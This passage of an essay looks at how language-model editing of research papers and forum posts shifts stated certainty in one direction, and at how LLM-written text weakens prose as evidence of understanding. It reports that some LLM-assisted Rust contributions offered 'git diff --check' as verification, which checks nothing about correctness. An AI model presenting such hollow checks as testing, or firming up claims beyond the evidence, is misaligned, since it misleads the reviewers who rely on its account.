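Errors that many authors make independently partly cancel out, but when one model edits many papers, the errors can all go in the same direction. Suppose that fifteen papers each report, with suitable caution, that a training method reduces deception, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrites all fifteen abstracts. At the rates that Belem and colleagues measured for that model, about three of the claims would become firmer on average, and there would be about a one in four chance that at least one became more tentative. A reviewer who read all fifteen would be more confident than the evidence justified, and reading more papers edited this way would not correct that.

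Several things make the real effect smaller. Authors use different models, and some that Belem and colleagues tested softened single findings about as often as they strengthened them. Authors also check the output, and many ask only for grammar corrections. People make shared errors too. Earlier research cited by Belem and colleagues found that about 30% of scientific findings became inflated as people passed them on through the media. But human habits differ between laboratories and change slowly, whereas a company can change how a model writes for all its users with one release.

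Alignment research also uses models to measure results. Belem and colleagues had a GPT model judge certainty, and Liao and colleagues had a DeepSeek model count caveats. If the model that edits a paper shares a blind spot with the one that scored the experiment, editing with that model won't reveal it. Both teams compared their judges with people or with other models, which remains the best protection.

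### Prose as a sign of understanding

Clear writing used to suggest that the author had spent time on the subject. A commenter on LessWrong called writing something yourself a "proof-of-work" that LLMs weaken or destroy. Programmers have the same problem. Rust Blog's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) describes how Rust's maintainers received dozens of LLM-written contributions, some from people who attempted risky changes to the compiler as their first contribution. Some contributors listed "git diff --check" as verification, which looks like something a careful programmer would mention, but the command only finds stray spaces and leftover conflict markers and doesn't test whether the code works.

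Rust's maintainers can check code by running it, and readers of an experimental alignment paper can sometimes rerun its test of deception on the same model. An argument about how a future system will behave can't be checked this way, so readers who can't judge it directly have mostly relied on the quality of the writing and the author's reputation. Once the quality of the writing is no longer a useful guide, they have only reputation to go by, which newcomers lack. Ruby's figures suggest that this has already begun, since a LessWrong moderator who sees a polished first post now has good reason to suspect that a model wrote it.

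Good prose was never a very reliable sign of clear thinking. It favoured native speakers and people with time to revise, and some confused arguments have always been well written. On forums, unlike at most journals, anyone can question an author in public within hours. An author who understands the argument can say which premise they would give up first, or what result would change their mind. But any author could paste the question into Claude and post its answer, so a live conversation would be a better test. STOC's video requirement is meant to serve a similar purpose for proofs.
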